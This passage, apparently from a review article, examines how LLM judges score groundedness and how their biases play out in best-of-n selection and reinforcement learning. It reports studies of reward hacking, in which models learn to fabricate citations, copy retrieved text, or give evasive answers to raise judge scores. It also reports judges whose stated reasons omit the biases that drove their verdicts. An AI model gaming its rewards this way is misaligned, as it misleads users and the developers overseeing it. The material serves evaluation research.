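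In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date, so its catch rate alone would have looked excellent. The four judges in the main study passed nearly all the answers with earlier dates, so they were comparing dates and not just flagging old documents. Editing the trial report provides the same check for drug D, because the same answer is true under one version of the report and false under the other.

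The study also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, which was that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

### Why the judge's explanation isn't enough

A judge can be influenced by something without mentioning it. Reading its explanations for signs that it favoured detail would be easier than testing the rubric, but could miss the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers and give a short reason. They labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels.

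| Judge, on factual explanations | Shift toward the answer labelled 2025 | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% |

An auditor reading GPT-4o's reasons would have found no mention of the dates. The dates appeared often in Gemma's and Qwen's reasons, but those models were about as biased as GPT-4o. When the judges compared creative writing, the dates never appeared in Gemma's reasons, yet its choices still shifted by 31 points.

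These judges are older, and they were prompted for a concise reason, which left little room to list every influence. The labels were also outside the answers, and a judge may be more likely to mention a citation inside an answer, as Auto-J did when it praised the unverified APA study. Still, a citation may affect the score even when the judge's reason never mentions it.

Nagl recommends having the judge quote its evidence, which makes a verdict easier to check. But Nagl notes that a quotation shows which passage the judge relied on, not whether the answer met the criterion.

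### Scoring claim by claim

If matched answers reveal a bias, the developer could retrain the judge on counterexamples, but changing the rubric or the scoring is usually easier. For example, the judge could score each claim separately, as FActScore does. An exact figure would then be one more claim that needs support, and would no longer improve the judge's general impression of the answer.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, compared this approach with overall scores. They had a model add errors to 100 correct answers in four steps. In one answer, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and then to August 5, 1781. A RAGAS metric that compares an answer's claims with a reference answer tracked the growing errors better than judges that gave one overall score. When Llama 3.3 70B was the overall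 judge, its scores had a correlation of −0.74 with the level of error, where −1 would be perfect.

The corrupted answers stayed specific, so the experiment shows that checking claims helps a judge notice errors, but not that it removes a preference for detail. Still, a judge grading on overall impression can easily miss a date that is off by one month.

Unlike FActScore, the RAGAS metric also measures how many of the reference's claims appear in the answer. "Some patients left early" would score badly because it includes none of the reference's figures, even though it is fully supported. "I don't know" would also score badly. The metric also requires the developer to have a reference answer for every question.

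Counting claims can also hide an error in the most important one. An answer with one invented dropout rate and nine correct background facts would have 90% of its claims supported, even if the user had asked only for the dropout rate. The developer can give the central claim more weight or set a separate pass mark for it.

One mistake can also count several times. If an answer wrongly states that 48 of 220 patients left, or 22%, the percentage is wrong because the count is wrong. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids examiners from penalising an error again in later steps that depend on it. A groundedness rubric could similarly count claims that fail for the same reason as one failure.

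### Writing a rubric for each question

A judge still needs criteria for what counts as support. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a separate rubric for each of 12,000 questions about audio clips. A model wrote each rubric in the form "Hallucinated if… Grounded if…". The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, looked for rules that caused disagreements, and had the model rewrite the rubrics.

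A rubric can wrongly penalise an answer for admitting uncertainty. In one example, a clip contains only a piano, but the question asks which violin technique the player uses. If the rubric requires the answer to correct the question, it fails the honest reply "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip." The solution is to accept either a correction or an admission of uncertainty, while still failing any answer that invents a technique.

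The researchers added features to the judge one at a time and measured its agreement with people. The rubrics brought the largest gain. Examples with human labels helped further, web search made little difference, and a clearer prompt brought another gain. The finished judge had a kappa of 0.797 with the human labels, 0.08 below the agreement between people. Nagl's review similarly identifies task-specific rubrics as the most effective way to bring model graders closer to human ones.

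A citation judge may still need search. Only half of the benchmark's questions allow it, and some of those can't be answered from any web page, such as which microphone recorded a clip. The researchers also added search after the rubrics and examples, so it could improve only the verdicts that were still wrong. They refined the judge on the same human labels they used to measure it, so the final agreement is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new answers.

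For drug D, the rubric might be: "Hallucinated if the answer gives a rate other than 14% or reports findings by Hallam and Reyes. Grounded if it gives the correct figure or admits that it does not know." This clearly separates answer B from answers A and C. But someone has to find the correct figure first, so the method suits a fixed test much better than live traffic. If a model writes the rubrics, a mistake in one will affect every system's score on that question.

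### No credit for a source until someone finds it

Another fix is to give a citation no credit until the judge finds both the source and a passage in it that supports the claim. Answer B then gains nothing from naming Hallam and Reyes. The rule removes only the credit for the citation, so the judge must still fail the 22% figure separately.

Soi and colleagues use a stricter rule for invented sources. Some of their questions mention a work that doesn't exist, such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", supposedly about a South Indian drum. Any description of what such a work contains counts as a hallucination, even after a disclaimer. "I haven't read the atlas, but it probably covers tuning" sounds cautious, but it counts as a hallucination because it implies that the atlas exists. On these questions, 12.5% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were hallucinations, compared with 95.2% of MiMo-Audio's.

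A real source behind a paywall also gets no credit under the basic rule, but the answer doesn't lose marks for citing it. The stricter rule requires proof that the source doesn't exist. Soi and colleagues had that proof because they invented the sources themselves, but a judge of ordinary answers often has only a failed search.

Giving the judge the result of an automatic lookup can make it check less carefully. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the judges could read the old and new standards and sometimes also received a line from a list of replacements. The researchers had removed half of the list's entries. The table covers the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing.

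| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the list was incomplete, all the judges except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost, but the warning also brought back false alarms about documents that newer ones had only updated. A judge using a citation index could similarly treat "not found" as proof of fabrication. The developer should tell the judge which works the index covers and have it grade the matched answers with and without the lookup result.

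### Score caps and rules about hedging

A short clause in the rubric can prevent one good quality from making up for a serious fault. *PReMISE*, a study from Amazon (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), presents a library of such clauses. One caps the score at 2 out of 5 if the answer contains a verifiably false claim. Under another, citing paper titles without discussing the papers' content doesn't count as demonstrating expertise.

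To test their rubrics, they had one model write attacks, answers meant to score high while violating the purpose of a criterion. A judge scored the answers, and a third model checked whether the high-scoring ones really exploited the rubric. Before any edits, 46.4% of the attacks succeeded. Editing the rubrics cut the success rate to 36.0% and barely changed agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519). Edits chosen only to stop attacks cut the rate to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488.

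More than a third of the attacks still worked after the more careful repair. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a small sample, people agreed with only 16 of the 22 exploits that the checking model identified. The experiment covered rubrics for general quality and many kinds of edit, so it doesn't show how much the cap on false claims would help a groundedness judge.

Roy and colleagues also found that a precise criterion can be easier to exploit than a vague one. Their rule that every claim should come from evidence gave the attacking model a clear target, which it could meet with unsupported citations and technical terms. Adding the word "evidence" to a rubric may therefore do little unless the judge has to find the evidence.

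A groundedness rubric needs to guard against unnecessary hedging as well as fabrication. It could include these two rules, which nobody seems to have tested together:

- Cap the score at 2 if the answer gives a figure or source that the supplied documents contradict.
- Give no credit for admitting ignorance of a figure that the supplied documents contain.

With the trial report, the first rule caps answer B and the second denies credit to answer C. Without a report that contains the figure, C can keep its credit. "About 14%, but I'm not sure" also keeps its credit, since it gives the figure. However, the cap would give an otherwise excellent answer with one wrong date the same maximum score as a mostly invented one.

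### An eligibility check for evasive answers

An evasive answer such as answer D may still pass under these rules. Soi and colleagues' prompt explicitly passes an answer that makes no checkable claim, which affects their rankings. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the ten models, at 36.1%, but it declined to answer about three quarters of the outside-knowledge questions on sound and speech. Declining was sometimes right, since many of the questions had no good answer, but the hallucination rate can't show how often.

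The current version of FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS benchmarks that uses supplied documents, handles evasive answers with Cheng and colleagues' separate check on whether an answer meets the user's request. D would fail this check because it gives no rate.

The eligibility check should only be able to disqualify an answer. Answer B looks very responsive to a judge that checks only whether it gives a dropout rate, so awarding points for eligibility would bring specificity bias back. If the check is pass/fail, B passes and goes on to the groundedness check, where it should fail.

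Answer C is again the difficult case, because if "meets the request" means "gives the figure", C fails even when the documents don't contain the figure. The rubric should therefore treat an admission of ignorance as eligible when the documents lack the answer, as Song and colleagues' rule would suggest. That adds another judgment the model can get wrong, so the matched answers should include cases where the documents contain the answer and cases where they don't.

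### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A developer who can't change the judge can try to remove the effect of specificity from its scores. Dubois and colleagues did this for length in AlpacaEval. A version for specificity might fit this model:

score = system + *b* × specificity + question difficulty + error

The developer then compares the systems at the same level of specificity. As the earlier example showed, the hedging and fabricating systems tie in this comparison, so the hedging system gets no credit for leaving out unsupported figures.

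The adjustment also removes credit for useful detail. If one system correctly reports 31 of 220 patients and another gives only a correct range, the two could receive the same score after the adjustment.

Specificity is harder to measure than length. Counting numbers and names misses other kinds of detail, and a model asked to rate specificity might have the same biases as the judge. Adjusting scores for specificity is therefore most useful as a check. If the adjustment reverses the order of two systems, the developer should look at their fabrications and hedges before trusting either ranking.

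### Making a guess cost more than "I don't know"

A scoring rule can reward honest uncertainty directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and telling the system how the test will score it:

- A correct answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- An error costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

If the system has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

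*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A system with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2 points, so the system should respond "I don't know". The rule works as intended only if the system's confidence is accurate. A system that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will answer and lose points on average.

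The rule changes the ranking of the two systems that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. At *t* = 0.75, the hedging system earns 60 points. The fabricating system earns the same 60 but loses 120 for its 40 errors, so it finishes with −60.

These results depend on knowing which answers are correct. If a biased judge makes that decision, a convincing fabrication can earn a point instead of losing three. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 60% of fabrications, and always recognises "I don't know". The expected totals are then:

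| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Accurate labels: hedging system | Accurate labels: fabricating system | Biased judge: hedging system | Biased judge: fabricating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −60 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −300 | 0 | −120 |

At *t* = 0.5, the biased judge still puts the fabricating system first. In general, a system gains points on average by inventing answers whenever the share of fabrications that the judge passes is greater than *t*. Raising *t* fixes the order but also increases the penalty when the judge wrongly fails a correct answer. At *t* = 0.9, these penalties cancel all the points that the hedging system earns, so it would do no better than a system that replied "I don't know" to every question.

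For this judge, *t* therefore has to be above 0.6 and below 0.9. If a judge passes fabrications as often as it passes correct answers, no threshold works. The developer needs either accuracy labels or a verifier that can find the evidence. A developer who uses a verifier has to measure its error rates against human labels before choosing *t*.

The rule also gives 0 to both C and D if the grader treats an evasive answer as no attempt, so separate rubric items are still needed to rank C higher.

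## What happens when the score selects or trains models

Developers also use a judge's scores to decide which answers users see, which system to release and what a model learns in training. Even if the judge's error stays the same size, it does more damage the more strongly developers select for high scores.

### Picking the highest score

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a question and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose a model has no data on the dropout rate for drug D. It admits this in 90% of its answers and makes up a figure in the other 10%. The judge from the two-system example gives an admission 2.5 and a made-up figure 4.0, so the user sees a made-up figure whenever at least one of the *n* answers contains one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

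| Answers to choose from | Chance that the user sees an invention | Mean score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.65 |
| 4 | 34% | 3.02 |
| 16 | 81% | 3.72 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 4.00 |

The same selection helps on questions that the model sometimes gets right, because this judge gives true answers a score of 4.5. Average accuracy could therefore rise even as the model almost stops admitting when it doesn't know the answer.

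A developer who tries dozens of versions and keeps the highest scorer may well also select one that invents more answers. In the two-system example, inventing answers to the 40 unknown questions raised the score as much as learning 30 more answers, and inventing is much easier than learning.

### Turning the score into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalises the model for drifting away from its original version, with a strength called β. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score difference ÷ β). The model above starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of inventing a figure, and answers with an invented figure score 1.5 higher. After training, it invents a figure 33% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β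 = 0.5, and 98% with β = 0.25.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces each one according to its advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a group has seven admissions of ignorance scored 2.5 and one invented answer scored 4.0. The invented answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each admission has −0.38. If the judge had given the invented answer only 2.6, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A tiny bias can therefore affect training as much as a large one when nothing else makes the scores differ. In practice, random variation in the scores and real differences in quality would weaken this effect.

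Reward hacking occurs when a model's score on a proxy rises while its performance on the real goal falls. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023. They found that training a model against one reward model past a certain point lowered its score from a second reward model, which they treated as the gold standard.

### Has training already rewarded fake citations?

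If the people or reward models that score answers give higher scores to answers that cite sources but never check those sources, training could teach a model to invent them. Naboulsi looked for signs of this in open-weight models in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

He used twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three families. Each family had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and versions from three successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The 900 questions covered US case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

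Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, and one stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer and did not mention sources. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fake, so an answer with no citations counted as honest.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
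|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they were more careful. Across all four prompts, the base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

The prompt for long answers tests whether requests for citations lead to fabrication just by making answers longer, with more room for mistakes. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 percentage points less often under this prompt than when asked for citations. The gap was only 12.6 points before Naboulsi corrected errors in his automatic lookup, so its size is uncertain, but its direction was the same before and after the correction. The prompt to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation to 31.9%, from 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

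Post-training raised fabrication on questions about obscure but real works from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but the increase wasn't significantly steeper than on well-known works. Naboulsi had specifically predicted that it would be steeper, because a model probably can't recall the citation for an obscure work, and a fake one would look just as good to a judge that doesn't check. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate turned slightly negative.

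In the larger set of models, asking for citations still raised fabrication in post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%. But it also raised fabrication in one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%. The fall in fabrication among base models therefore holds only for the original three.

Reward hacking doesn't easily explain the timing of the rise. The odds of fabrication were already about 10 times the base level after the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. They were 17 times the base level after each of the next two stages. The examples might have come from models shaped by earlier rewards, but the study can't show this.

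Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would favour the models that fabricate more. He built a simple preference model that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible their author names and venues looked. It scored the finished OLMo 2 higher than the base version in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs, but in only 51.6% of the pairs with equal numbers of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded the number of citations, not their plausible form.

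The number of citations clearly explains most of the preference, but the evidence that their form has no effect is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, and counting each tie as half a win almost guarantees a result close to 50%. Many of those pairs probably had no citations to compare. In the 48 pairs that weren't ties, the preference model chose the finished model 38 times. Half of the preference model's training answers came from post-trained models, and it seems to have been trained without any human choices. The results therefore show that counting citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that the reward models used in real training count citations.

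Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that this is unproven. The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. If a model is asked for two sources, can't look any up, and tries to comply, it will invent them even if no reward ever favoured inventions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

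His models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave very differently. The latest models almost never cite nonexistent academic sources, according to *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. That analysis reused prompts that had led older models to invent references. On the harder questions in HalluHard, models from late 2025 still gave many bad references when they couldn't search.

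### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did control the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, in some runs and from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers but did not influence training.

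Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just started to meet, according to the training judge. They measured how much of this apparent progress was false:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

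In most of these errors, the judge passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited answers with claims they didn't contain, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but lacked the precise claim. These errors don't look like specificity bias and, if anything, reward vagueness.

With the strong judge, a different problem appeared in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the same panel preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

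Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and fault criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Even a judge without specificity bias would reward answer B under a criterion such as "states the dropout rate".

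Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each configuration only once. The panel might also have disliked the longer answers for their length. The trained model still improved on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors. Its score rose until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

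The researchers also found a way to detect when the panel's score peaks without using a panel. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

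### When the reward is groundedness

A groundedness rubric mostly tells the judge what to penalise, so it should discourage invented detail. But a model can raise its groundedness score without getting better at supporting what it writes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support as the reward. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies from the passages, the reward is:

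reward = support rate of its own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of its own sentences)

Human annotators of the RAGTruth dataset found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would score 91.9% and one that copies 90% would score 97.1%, even though the second model's own sentences are no more reliable.

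The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and then tried two standard defences. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
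|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three trained models scored higher than the original but gave fewer correct answers. The penalty for copying led to many evasive answers, much like D.

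Their own method gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it, the passages support it, and it adds something to what the question already says. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the method cut the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support by a median of 38%, and the answers contained 46% more supported ones. Two model judges rated the resulting answers about equal to the original model's. One drawback is that exact quotations get no credit, even when the best answer is to repeat a line from the trial report.

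Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, found the same copying with a reward that takes even less compute, word overlap, used as a proxy for what judges score. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, against 0.51 for the base model. These figures count only answers that a model stated itself. Accuracy was lower in models that copied more (a correlation of −0.74 across twelve trained models), but models kept their accuracy when they gave their answer before they started copying.

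A judge without a reference answer would rate the copied text as highly faithful, so its scores wouldn't reveal the lost accuracy. RAGAS's faithfulness measure also returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the models that copied most, compared with 4% to 7% for the base model, so its averages left out many of the affected answers. Penalizing the format of the answer, a common safeguard against gaming, made the copying worse.

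Rewarding citations to real sources doesn't guarantee better answers. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained with a fixed reward for citing authentic statutes. This model scored higher on that reward than a model trained on a different schedule, but did worse on the legal task.

These results suggest that the harm depends on what the judge can check. A model trained against a judge that can't check sources could learn to invent them, whereas one trained against a judge that does check them may learn to copy or to say very little.

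### Which mistakes a model learns

Some judging errors spread much further than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain. When a judge rewarded one wrong answer, the model memorised it only for that question. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its scores then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the loss.

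Specificity bias is also an error about a whole kind of answer, so it would probably spread to new questions. This is an extrapolation, because the mistakes in that study concerned a subject, not a style of answering. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in a rubric judge and watch for when the model starts to exploit it. A researcher could test this the same way, by planting a small bonus for unsupported figures and measuring how quickly the trained model begins to invent them.

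Yue and Vance also trained a model without a judge, rewarding it for giving the answer that appeared in most of its own samples from before training. This method matched the reward from training with the answer key, and the model kept answering questions about former capitals.

### Rewards that improved grounding

Training can improve grounding when the reward depends on evidence and covers honest refusals. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ground-GRPO, a method that uses three rewards. A program looks for the reference answer in each statement, an entailment model checks whether the cited document supports the statement, and the third reward, for refusals, depends on whether the documents contain an answer.

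Applied to drug D, with A citing the trial report and counted as one statement, the rules give these points (leaving out the reward for correct formatting):

| Answer | Documents contain the figure | Documents lack the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A, specific and true | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, specific fabrication | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal in the standard wording | 0 | Up to 1 |

Answer B earns its half point for attempting a question that the documents can answer, and its false detail adds nothing to the score. When the documents lack the figure, only a refusal scores. This is close to Song and colleagues' rule for when a refusal counts as grounded. But the program detects refusals by their similarity to one stock sentence, so answer C would probably not be rewarded, because it uses its own words and adds a useful pointer to the trial report.

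The researchers measured the results with Trust-Score, Song and colleagues' average of answer correctness, appropriate refusals and citation quality. Models that reason before answering gained an average of 11.5 points, compared with 7.0 for those that don't. But without reasoning, Qwen3 4B fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on ASQA, and Llama 3.1 8B went from answering almost nothing to answering everything, including questions it should have refused. Trust-Score measures much the same things as the reward, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

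In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) made questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question without the source passage, but the judge had the passage when grading the answer. The model therefore couldn't score well by copying from it.

The trained model earned 71.7% of the available marks on new questions and beat the original on four outside tests of mathematics and science. These results are encouraging, but none of them measures how often the model invents details. The rubrics also have no negative weights, so a wrong guess scores lower than "I don't know" only if some criterion penalises it. Otherwise, guessing carries no penalty, as under the abstention rule with *t* = 0.

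Splitting the reward into many criteria makes it less noisy. If the judge's errors are independent, averaging ten equally weighted criteria cuts the error variance to a tenth. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that systematic errors don't average away, and specificity bias is a systematic error.

Training with a grounding reward may also have no effect. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), accuracy stayed at about 0.30 for Qwen2.5 3B and about 0.38 for the 7B version after light training with such a reward. The number of citations per answer also hardly changed.

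The training score tends to rise whether the model improves or only learns the judge's quirks, so a higher score can't show which has happened. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore used two judges that were not used in training. These judges saw a reference answer but not the rubric, and their ratings confirmed the gains from training with an expert-guided rubric.

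*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check that can run throughout training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the researchers track the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. To watch for specificity bias, a developer could include questions whose documents lack the answer and record how often the model invents one.
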